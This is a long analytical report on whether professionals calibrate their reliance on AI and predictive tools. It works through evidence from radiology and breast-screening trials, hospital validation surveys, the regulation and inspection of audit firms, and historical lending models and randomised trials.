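An experiment with radiologists does more to explain why doctors gain so little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave more than 225 radiologists an AI tool for reading chest X-rays. Moehring says in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, an interview with Krass (2025), that the AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but that seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did shift their own assessments towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI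 was confident, especially that a patient was healthy, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

The researchers compared each radiologist's answers with those of someone who used Bayes' rule to combine the two sources of information correctly. They found that radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight and treated it as independent of their own. Both assessments are based on the same X-ray, so a faint shadow can make both uncertain. A radiologist who treats the AI's uncertainty as new evidence counts the shadow twice.

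A doctor can therefore trust a tool too little and still overestimate how much it adds. Telling radiologists to rely on the AI more would address the first error but could make the second worse.

Moehring and colleagues also ran an experiment with fact-checkers, who overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mostly because they overrated their own information. The radiologists, in contrast, gave about the right weight to their own reading of an X-ray, perhaps because they had read so many. A hospital doctor who dismisses good advice from an AI may therefore be judging her own skill accurately and be wrong only about the tool, so dismissing the advice isn't enough to show that she is overconfident in herself.

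Doctors can resist language models in the same way. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Unlike the trial in Pakistan, this one compared AI with no AI. GPT-4 is an old model, and doctors are now more used to such tools, so the result is weak evidence about how much they gain today. But it does show that hospitals can't predict how accurate a doctor will be with a tool from how accurate the tool is on its own.

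### When AI replaced part of a human check

The strongest evidence that a health service can safely give up some human checking comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each woman's mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the software's scores and the areas it had marked.

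This cut the number of readings by 44%. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, and Sánchez sets them beside the trial's earlier reports:

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
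| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This trial is so informative because it counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A clinic that drops a second reading usually can't tell what the second reader would have caught. In the trial, women whose cancer had gone undetected could later develop symptoms and be diagnosed, so the researchers had a record of many of the misses in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. With AI support, it was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

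Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI reduced them, but it makes a large increase unlikely, which is what matters most when a service wants to remove a check. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48).

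The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Finding those raises the sensitivity figure but can lead to unnecessary treatment. If 1 of the extra 1.4 cancers was of this kind, sensitivity for the rest would be about 78%, still above the 73.8% for double reading. The trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

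These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Researchers in those experiments chose how often the AI would be wrong, whereas the Swedish trial tested the whole service with the errors the software actually made. Radiologists may well have followed some of those errors, but the gains elsewhere outweighed them.

MASAI measured how accurate a screening service was, not how confident its staff were. But a service that drops most second readings after such a trial has good grounds for confidence. Those grounds are weaker for a hospital with different software, less experienced radiologists or patients who already have symptoms. If such a hospital cited the Swedish result without a local test, its confidence would be based on another service's performance.

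Colonoscopy is another example of a clear benefit, with a possible drawback. AI software can highlight suspicious tissue during the procedure. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely.

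That fall comes from a comparison of two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it. If the loss of skill is real, a clinic could become overconfident about how well its doctors perform without the software, which it rarely measures. Its published detection rate would look excellent while the software was running, and its managers might not know how much worse the doctors would do during an outage.

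Trials as informative as MASAI are rare. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published from 2015 to October 2025. About 86% reported positive results, but these included user satisfaction and time savings as well as accuracy, and many studies took place in controlled settings. Only 86 of the 140 compared people using AI with people working without it. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 mainly asked people about it. Relatively few studies examined calibration, patient outcomes or effects on the wider health system. The medical literature therefore contains much more evidence that AI can help clinicians than evidence about whether they know how much it helps.

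### How many hospitals test their tools?

A tool that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients or records. Sánchez gives the example of a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was already in use when researchers tested it independently. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, was 0.63, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

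Hospitals can look for such problems through local validation, testing a tool on their own cases and outcomes instead of relying on the supplier's figures. The best data on how many do so come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers of 2,425 US hospitals (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to get worse. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of these users had tested their models for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had tested for bias, such as a model making more errors for some patient groups than for others.

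A federal data brief has since added the results for 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records. Those hospitals answered as follows when asked how many of their models they had evaluated on local data:

| Type of evaluation in 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
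|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The brief's headline figure, that 82% of hospitals evaluated accuracy, includes hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. Without those hospitals, the figure is 71%, up from 63% in 2023. This stricter measure is also the better comparison for the 61% from Nong and colleagues, which is much closer to 63% than to the 80% of hospitals that had tested at least a few models in 2023. Testing for bias rose faster, from 44% to 57% on the stricter measure.

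*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models were not built into their health records. It found that 65.6% of hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy. Just under half (46.7%) had also tested most of their models for bias and monitored most of them after introduction. About a third (32.6%) had done none of the three for most of their models, although some of these hospitals will have tested a few.

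In the federal brief, among hospitals that used models, 76% of those in a hospital group had tested most or all of them for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Nong points out that hospitals with fewer resources tend to buy models off the shelf, and that suppliers may have designed these for very different patients. If so, the hospitals that would learn the most from testing models on their own patients are the least likely to do it.

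The gap may be narrower than it looks, because the survey asked about tests on data "from your hospital or health system". If a health system tested a model at its large city hospital, its small rural hospitals could truthfully report an evaluation that included few of their own patients.

Hospitals that test their predictive models less were also less likely to be using generative AI. Among users of predictive models, Everson and colleagues found that 28% of hospitals that did none of the three checks consistently were already using generative AI in their health records, compared with 40% of those that did all three. But a sizeable group still has new tools and little practice in checking old ones. The figures imply that about 23% of the hospitals using both kinds of AI did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models.

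*CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a newer survey, published in August 2026, of executives at 27 US health systems. It found that 92% of these organisations tested AI before using it, but only 44% had a dedicated data platform or test environment. The sample is far too small to show a trend since 2024. Hospitals may soon have more reason to test AI, because the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026 that covers validation and monitoring (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*).

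### Is using an untested tool a sign of overconfidence?

A hospital that has not tested a tool on its own patients has no local evidence to justify confidence in it, but the hospital is not necessarily overconfident. Its managers may doubt the tool, or the tool may be better than they think. Like the dermatologists, its doctors might be ignoring good advice because nobody has shown them how good it is.

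How a hospital uses the tool's output is more revealing. Suppose two hospitals use the same untested model to predict which patients will fall. One adds visits for patients with high scores and leaves the nurses' usual rounds unchanged, so any patient the model misses gets the same care as before. The other cancels some rounds for patients with low scores, so it is relying on the model to miss very few patients who will fall. Both hospitals would give the same answer in the national survey, even though only the second has made patients' safety depend on the model's unchecked accuracy.

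A hospital can also have reasonable evidence for a model without testing it locally, such as good results at a nearby hospital with similar patients or a randomised trial that supports it. The case for a local test is strongest when the hospital's patients, equipment or way of working differ from those in the original evidence.

Hospitals that have tested their tools can be overconfident too. The survey listed sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, but neither measures calibration. A hospital could say it had evaluated all its models without comparing predicted risks with what happened. It might then plan for too few readmissions, as the invented lender reserved for too few defaults. The survey also had no questions about what the tests had found or whether hospitals had stopped using any model as a result.

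The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, but 15% of those whose hospitals used predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone had tested its accuracy. Some of these models may have passed careful tests in a clinical department without the respondent knowing. In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and IT staff were among them in only 41%. But shared responsibility makes it easier for each group to assume another has done the checking.

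The surveys didn't record how many errors managers expected from a tool or how many it made, so they can't show whether hospitals are overconfident.

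## What has happened in audit firms?

Britain's six largest audit firms all test new tools before using them, which not every hospital does. But when their regulator reviewed the firms, none formally measured whether the tools improved audits. Audit firms also find it harder than hospitals to learn from mistakes, because years can pass before anyone discovers that a company's accounts were wrong.

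### What an audit opinion claims

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are "true and fair". Accounts can meet that standard without every figure being right, because auditors are looking for material errors. An error is material if it could influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts, according to *Audit Thematic Reviews*, a list of reports by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors.

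They offer "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. They can't check every transaction, and some figures, such as the value of a factory, depend on guesses about the future. Their aim is to reduce audit risk, the chance of approving accounts that contain a material error, to an acceptably low level. Auditing standards don't set a percentage for this, but textbooks break it into two parts:

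audit risk = chance that the accounts contain a material error × chance that the audit misses it

Suppose 20 of an audit firm's 100 clients have a material error in their draft accounts, and the firm's auditors catch 90% of these errors. The firm will wrongly approve two sets of accounts. If it then buys an AI tool, drops some older checks and catches only 75%, it will wrongly approve five. If it still expects to wrongly approve only two, it has become overconfident.

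Auditors have to be sceptical because the client's managers prepare the accounts, supply much of the evidence and often benefit if profits look high. Professional scepticism means questioning what managers say and looking for evidence that they are wrong. Auditors often failed to do this before they had AI. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) lists common causes of weak scepticism, including relying too much on the previous year's work and favouring evidence that confirms an existing view.

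### What the tools do

The most established tools look for suspicious journals, which are entries in a company's ledger. Managers can use false journals to inflate profits. Auditors traditionally searched for them with fixed rules, such as flagging entries posted at odd hours. AI tools instead compare each journal with the rest and score how unusual it is.

An AI tool that flags unusual entries can miss a fraud that happens regularly, because its entries look normal. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) follows an imaginary firm as it introduces such a tool. For this reason, the firm keeps some fixed rules and combines their results with the AI's score.

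The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes two examples of generative tools that read documents. One summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings and points out matters that could affect the audit. The other reads sales contracts and extracts terms that could lead a company to record revenue wrongly, such as refunds or payments that depend on later events. It gives each contract a risk score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold.

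In its annual review, the FRC reported that transaction scoring and automated matching of evidence were increasingly common in the audits it inspected, but that it had seen only limited use of generative AI. Some firms had begun using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, so later inspections will probably find more of it.

### What the six largest firms measured

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approved automated tools for use in audits. It covered technology, including AI, that auditors use to assess risks or obtain evidence. The firms sent their information in the second quarter of 2024, and the FRC published its findings in June 2025.

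The firms call the approval process certification. Staff who want a new tool make a business case, and specialists in audit methods usually help design it. Before release, the firm tests whether the tool produces reliable results, for example by comparing its output with an answer the testers already know. Many tools then go through a pilot, sometimes on lower-risk audits. The firms knew much more about whether a tool worked than about whether it improved audits:

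| Question | What the firms did |
|---|---|
| Does the tool work as intended? | All six tested this before release |
| Does it fit the firm's audit methods? | Most recorded the views of their methods specialists |
| When should staff not use it? | Two recorded its limits on the certification form; others relied on training and guidance |
| How many audit teams use it? | Firms generally counted this only for widely used tools, mainly to manage licences |
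| Does it improve audits? | No firm formally monitored this |

Some firms had never formally certified certain older tools, although they said they had tested them when they were introduced. Firms usually recertified a tool only when it changed, and only one firm required recertification at least every three years. The firms accepted that their existing processes might not cover the extra risks of AI, and were planning to change those processes.

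A tool can pass every test and still fail to improve an audit. It might flag the right 50 journals, but auditors might then accept the managers' explanations too easily, or do less work on the journals it doesn't flag. Something similar may have happened to the stock analysts who had FactSet's AI tool. Their forecasts became less accurate, even though the information in their reports seemed as useful as before.

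Without monitoring, the firms' confidence that their tools improved audits was largely untested. That doesn't prove the firms were overconfident, just as a lack of testing didn't prove it of the hospitals. The review doesn't record how many errors each firm expected to catch with a tool or how many it caught. Some firms may have learned about a tool's effects informally, since their investigations into the causes of poor audits sometimes considered the use of tools.

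One firm reported how often staff used certain tools, compared with a target. Such a target can encourage staff to try a useful tool, but it can also make a tool that adds nothing look successful because people use it. Licence counts are weak evidence of quality for the same reason.

The review also doesn't show how firms test generative AI. In 2024, firms used it mainly for chatbots and other productivity aids, which fell outside the review's definition of an audit tool. The FRC plans a separate review of how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI in audits.

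### How much should a firm rely on a tool?

The FRC's 2025 guidance asks firms to record why they are confident that an AI tool works, when staff should use it, and how training helps them avoid automation bias. It added no new legal requirements. Its hypothetical example of journal testing shows how auditors can learn about a tool's mistakes from items it didn't flag.

In the case, the tool flags several journals because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description. The auditors check them and find that the amounts are correct. They then ask why correct entries looked unusual, rather than dismissing the flags as false alarms, and examine similar journals that the tool had treated as normal. Those journals have the wrong description, though none is fraudulent.

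The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) announced the second set of guidance in March 2026 and described it as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. Agentic systems can carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. The accountancy body ACCA notes in a piece of the same title that the FRC wasn't responding to known failures in audits, so the guidance isn't evidence that the tools had caused harm.

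The FRC's guidance separates the risk that a tool gives a bad answer from the risk that an auditor misuses a good one. For example, an auditor might ask a tool to summarise the leases in a set of contracts, then mistake the result for a summary of everything in the contracts. The FRC also warns that a firm's own methods may allow staff to rely on a tool more than auditing standards permit. This could make the whole organisation overconfident even if its auditors follow instructions.

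In the two generative AI examples, the right amount of checking depends on what the imaginary firm already knows. Auditors who use the minutes tool still have to read the minutes themselves, because the firm isn't sure that current models are reliable enough without this check. They check the contract tool less, considering whether its results fit what they know about the client but not reviewing how it classified each contract. The FRC identifies the main risk to the firm's methods from the contract tool as overestimating how well it finds risky contracts, and therefore how much assurance the audit provides.

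Suppose a client has 1,000 contracts, of which 30 record revenue wrongly. In the firm's tests, the tool picked out 90% of such contracts, so managers expect it to miss three. But this client uses unfamiliar wording, and the tool picks out only 60%. It selects 100 contracts for testing, and auditors find 18 of the 30 among them. The other 12 are among the 900 contracts that nobody tested, so the result may still look like a success.

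The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for signs of trouble in the contracts the tool didn't select. Testing some of them would provide better evidence, but testing at one client usually isn't enough to show whether the tool misses more errors than expected. A random sample of 60 from the 900 unselected contracts would have a 57% chance of including at least one of the 12 errors. If the tool had missed only the expected three, the chance would still be 19%. The difference would be hard to miss if the firm took the same sample at 50 similar clients, because it would find about 40 errors instead of the expected 10.

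In its guidance, the FRC argues that a firm can accept more mistakes from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material error. The same reasoning can justify replacing a second radiologist with AI after a good trial, but an audit firm rarely has a comparable trial. The FRC also accepts that it may be impossible to compare the strength of AI and traditional evidence in numbers. Firms then have to use professional judgement, and nobody can check the calibration of that judgement if they never turn it into an expected number of errors.

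The FRC says in its guidance that a language model can usefully review another model's work, or even its own if given different instructions. This may catch some mistakes, but agreement between models isn't an independent check if they fail on the same questions, as the models tested by Kelly and colleagues often did.

### What have inspectors found?

British inspection results don't clearly show that AI has made audits better or worse. The Financial Reporting Council inspected 116 audits in its 2025/26 cycle and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. The number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three. These figures measure the quality of audit work and don't separate audits that used AI from those that didn't.

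The results for different parts of an audit are also hard to interpret. Firms have used automated analysis of journals and revenue for several years. Journals were among the areas the FRC inspected most often, but not among those with the most significant findings. Revenue had the second-highest number of findings, with problems in 24% of the inspections that covered it. Judging revenue can require difficult decisions about contracts, so the difference may have little to do with the tools.

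American results have improved much more. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. Among the audits it inspected at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the deficiency rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025.

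CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives firms that introduced AI during this period reasons to be cautious about crediting their new tools for better results. Its author calculates that chance alone would produce the overall fall in 2025 only once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, so something else probably changed, and it may have been the inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The author suspects that the regulators became more lenient, but admits that this is speculation.

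The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own body, is more positive. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) interprets the lower rates as meaningful progress, but notes that inspections don't fully assess a firm. Neither source measures the effect of AI, which would require comparing similar audits with and without a particular tool.

US officials have recognised the risk of relying too much on AI but have given firms less detailed advice. In December 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said that AI had improved risk assessment and also raised the issue of over-reliance, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. A month earlier, board member Christina Ho had called for clear guidance on checking AI models (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting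 but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

Existing American rules cover some uses of technology. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* explains that auditors who use technology to test transactions must investigate the items it flags. But the PCAOB did not write these rules specifically for AI, and they don't cover how a firm governs its AI tools. Investigating flagged items helps auditors deal with false alarms, but it won't reveal most of the errors a tool missed.

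Firms may also have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their tools can do. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FRC warned firms not to overhype AI in order to sell clients extra services. The FRC was concerned that sharing insights from AI with clients could threaten auditors' independence, though *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) notes that it did not ban the use of AI. A firm that has promoted a tool to clients may be less keen to look for its failures, although a sales pitch doesn't prove what the firm's leaders believe.

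### Older evidence in both directions

Auditors can also trust AI too little. In an experiment reported in *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors reviewed a complex estimate by a client's managers and received evidence contradicting it from either their firm's AI system or a human specialist. Those who received the evidence from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the managers' figure, especially when the managers had based their estimate on relatively objective inputs.

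An auditor who ignores an AI may be accepting the client's figure, whereas a dermatologist who ignores one usually falls back on their own diagnosis. Distrust of the tool can therefore make an auditor less sceptical of the client. The experiment measured how much the auditors adjusted the estimate, not how confident they were, so it shows a kind of under-reliance but can't show whether they were overconfident.

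Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) found more encouraging results in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* They used more than 310,000 employee résumés to estimate how much the 36 largest audit firms had invested in staff with AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in recent AI investment was associated with a 5.0% reduction in the likelihood of a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

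Firms that invested more in AI also employed 7.1% fewer accounting staff after four years. This suggests that some firms reduced human work without making audits worse. But firms that invest in AI may also improve their training or choose less risky clients, and either could reduce restatements. The researchers measured audit quality, so the results don't show whether the firms knew how much their tools were helping.

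Both studies appeared before ChatGPT was released. They are useful evidence of how auditors and firms responded to earlier AI, but today's models can read and explain documents in ways those systems could not. Auditors may find the newer models more persuasive, whether they are right or wrong.

### Why do audit mistakes surface so late?

A restatement is strong evidence that an auditor approved incorrect accounts, but it can take years to appear. Someone first has to discover the error, perhaps a new finance chief, a whistleblower or a regulator. If nobody does, the firm's records continue to show a successful audit. The number of restatements can also fall without any improvement in auditing if people become worse at finding errors.

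Audit errors can take years to come to light, which can make a new tool look better than it is. Suppose a firm signs 1,000 opinions a year, and 20 of them are wrong. Half of those errors come to light within four years and lead to ten restatements. The firm then introduces a tool that raises the number of wrong opinions to 30 a year. After one year, only a fifth of the new errors have come to light, leading to six restatements. A manager who compares six with ten will think the tool has reduced errors, when it has increased them by half. To avoid this mistake, the firm has to compare both groups of audits after the same amount of time.

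Inspections provide earlier evidence, but they are still slow. The FRC's *Key findings and good practice* (2025), published in October, covered audits for financial years ending between June 2022 and May 2024. Even the most recent of these ended about 17 months before publication. An audit firm may have replaced its AI model several times in that time.

Another limit of inspections is that inspectors judge whether auditors gathered enough evidence, while a calibration test depends on whether the accounts were right. Auditors can do poor work on accurate accounts, or careful work that misses a well-hidden fraud. Inspectors can therefore find that a firm had too little evidence for its confidence without showing that its opinion was wrong.

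Even a complete record of wrong audit opinions would not be enough to measure a firm's calibration, because the opinions don't state a probability of being right. The firm would also have to record, before the results came in, how many errors it expected.

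## What has happened in lending?

A lender's default model gives each borrower a probability of default. Unlike an audit opinion, these probabilities show how many defaults to expect, and within a few years the lender can compare that number with how many borrowers defaulted. Lending therefore offers some unusually direct evidence on calibration, though most studies measure profits or defaults rather than how confident people were.

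### Default models before the subprime crisis

The clearest historical case of institutions trusting a predictive tool too much comes from American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied loans issued from 1997 to 2006. Investors and rating agencies judged these loans with statistical models, not modern AI. The models relied on a few recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

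Lenders could also use soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database. A loan officer might suspect from an interview that an applicant was about to lose their job, or that someone had inflated the value of the house. Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders stopped collecting this information as securitisation spread. In securitisation, a lender sells its loans to investors, who then bear the losses. The share of subprime loans sold this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

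Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score and 200 of them would default. The lender interviews everyone, spots 120 of the 200 and refuses them. It makes 880 loans, of which 80 default, so a model fitted to its records will predict a default rate of 9% for people with this score. The lender then starts selling its loans. Investors can't verify an impression from an interview, so they pay the same for every loan with that score. The interviews no longer earn back their cost, so the lender drops them and lends to all 1,000. Now 20% default, more than twice the predicted rate, although the applicants have not changed.

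In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in subprime borrowers' interest rates. By 2006 they explained 50%, which suggests that lenders were using much less other information. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) conclude that lenders came to set rates using only the information they reported to investors.

To measure the damage, the researchers fitted a default model to about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common. They then used it to predict how many later borrowers would default within two years:

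| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

This model predicted 77 defaults for every 1,000 loans made in 2006, but 332 defaulted. Its predictions were already too low for loans made in 2001, and the gap widened every year.

Falling house prices explain part of the gap. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year with newer loans, the error for 2006 fell from 25.5 percentage points to 15.1. When they also added the later change in house prices, which no forecaster could have known, the error fell to 6.1. The remaining error isn't a reliable estimate of the harm from losing soft information, because refitting also trained the model on several years in which lending had already deteriorated. But house prices can't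 explain the earlier errors, because prices were still rising when loans from 2001 to 2004 defaulted more often than predicted.

Loan databases don't record soft information, so the researchers had to infer that it had disappeared. Two of their checks support this. From 2003, the errors were larger for borrowers who had supplied little paperwork about their income, for whom an interview would have been most useful. When the researchers used the same method to predict defaults on loans with little income paperwork from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, the average error was less than 1 point. The range of interest rates charged to people with the same credit score also narrowed, which counts against another possible explanation, that cheaper funding encouraged lenders to accept riskier borrowers. Accepting riskier borrowers would have widened the range.

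The table measures the calibration of the researchers' own model, which is similar to one used by the rating agency Standard & Poor's. It doesn't directly show what any institution believed. To investigate that, the researchers looked at securities with the top rating, AAA, whose holders lose money only after other investors have absorbed a certain amount of losses. If the rating agencies had foreseen the extra defaults, they should have required other investors to absorb more losses first for the groups of loans that the model misjudged most. The researchers found little or no sign of this, and concluded that the agencies either hadn't noticed the change in lending or had chosen to overlook it. Only the first would be overconfidence. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%.

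A modern machine-learning model fitted to the same loans would not necessarily have avoided the problem, because it would also have learned what a credit score meant when lenders still interviewed people. A longer loan history could have made the predictions worse by adding more loans from the period of careful lending. The researchers warn that bank regulations based on such models could fail for the same reason.

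### Credit scores that made committees work harder

A score doesn't always lead people to check less. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, ran a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to small businesses averaged less than $1,300. Each branch had a committee that discussed every application. Its members were the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. They could approve or reject the application, refer it to a regional manager, or send the officer back for more information.

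The bank had commissioned a statistical model that estimated each applicant's risk of default. For four months, eight branches used it on a random selection of applications. The committee learned whether it would get a score only when it met to discuss the case, so the loan officer couldn't have prepared scored cases differently from the others.

Without a score, committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application and reached a decision on 89% of them. With a score, they spent about 45 seconds longer and reached a decision on a further 4.6%. They referred about half as many applications to regional managers. The extra time went on applications that were already slow to evaluate, so committees seem to have been working through hard cases they would otherwise have left undecided.

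The researchers tested whether committees were responding to the information in the score or to the knowledge that everyone in the room would see it. For some applications, they told the committee that a score was coming but asked for a provisional decision first. Committees reached a provisional decision on 3.9% more of these applications than when no score was coming. The increase was 5.2% after they saw the score, so three quarters of the effect had appeared before they saw it.

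Paravisini and Schoar's explanation is that the loan officer knows more about the applicant than anyone else on the committee, and may not take the trouble to pass it all on. An officer who gives a vague account of a borrower risks embarrassment if a clear score appears a few minutes later. Although provisional decisions weren't binding, committees hardly ever changed them. They never reversed a provisional rejection, and they referred only one case to the manager after provisionally deciding it. This suggests that committees weren't committing themselves more readily just because they could change their minds later.

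The trial measured effort, decisions and loan results, but not how confident committee members were. They decided more cases without the regional manager, which could be a sign of greater confidence. Average loan sizes and default rates didn't change, so there is no evidence that any added confidence was misplaced. But the scores changed what happened to only about 1 application in 20. If the default rate on those loans had risen from 10% to 20%, the bank's overall rate would have risen by only about half a point, which would be easy to miss.

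BancaMia's committees had better reasons to keep collecting soft information than the American mortgage lenders did. Their bonuses depended partly on whether borrowers repaid, while a lender that had sold its mortgages lost little when one defaulted. BancaMia's score also relied partly on loan officers' impressions, such as how well organised a business seemed, so it would have been less useful if they had stopped visiting applicants.

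### Machines that decide alone

Replacing people altogether can also improve lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied an American company that buys car loans from dealers, mostly loans to people with poor credit. From the end of 2012, the company randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to software alone, and whichever received it decided whether to bid for the loan and at what price.

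In a sample of 140,000 loans, those handled by the software earned 10.2% more profit than those handled by human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Both figures are relative. About 23.5% of the underwriters' loans defaulted, so the software's rate was about 1.6 percentage points lower. The software bought roughly as many loans as the underwriters did, so its better results didn't come merely from buying fewer loans.

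The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly steady.

One likely reason is that people struggle to weigh dozens of facts at once. Another is that the company competed with other lenders for each loan and paid its underwriters commission, which gave them a motive to win loans by offering interest rates that were too low for the risk. The software set higher rates. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from removing the influence of commission, and the company might have achieved some of the same improvement by paying its staff differently.

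The experiment measured profit and defaults, not calibration, and it couldn't show whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. Towards the end of the period, managers sent more applications to the software because they had become more confident that it worked. They had good reason to be, because by then they had several years of results from a randomised comparison between the software and their own staff.

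### When overrides help

Many lenders fall between these extremes and use software that recommends a decision, which a person can override. Overrides add value only if people make them selectively. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default. It profits from a group of borrowers only if fewer than 1 in 6 default. If its software refuses 200 applicants, of whom 40 would default, overriding every refusal would lose $40,000.

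Now suppose a loan officer interviews all 200 and picks the 100 who seem most reliable. If only 12 of those default, the lender makes $28,000 that the software would have missed. The interviews gave her real soft information. But if she then becomes too sure of her judgement and relies on it where it doesn't help, approving the other 100 as well, 28 of those default and the lender loses $68,000 on them.

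Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested where such discretion is useful. They worked with an American credit-information platform used by suppliers that sell to businesses on credit. The platform's neural network predicts whether each customer will pay late, then recommends a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limits, and told them to base their adjustments on their own expertise and private knowledge. The suppliers without a slider could still depart from the recommendations, but did so less.

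Suppliers with the slider moved credit between customers without extending more overall. Afterwards, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. All of this benefit came from private companies with neither public accounts nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference to credit risk for public companies or for private companies with a social media presence. Researchers have usually assumed that a lender's personal knowledge matters most for small private companies. This result suggests that software could already substitute for that knowledge in many cases.

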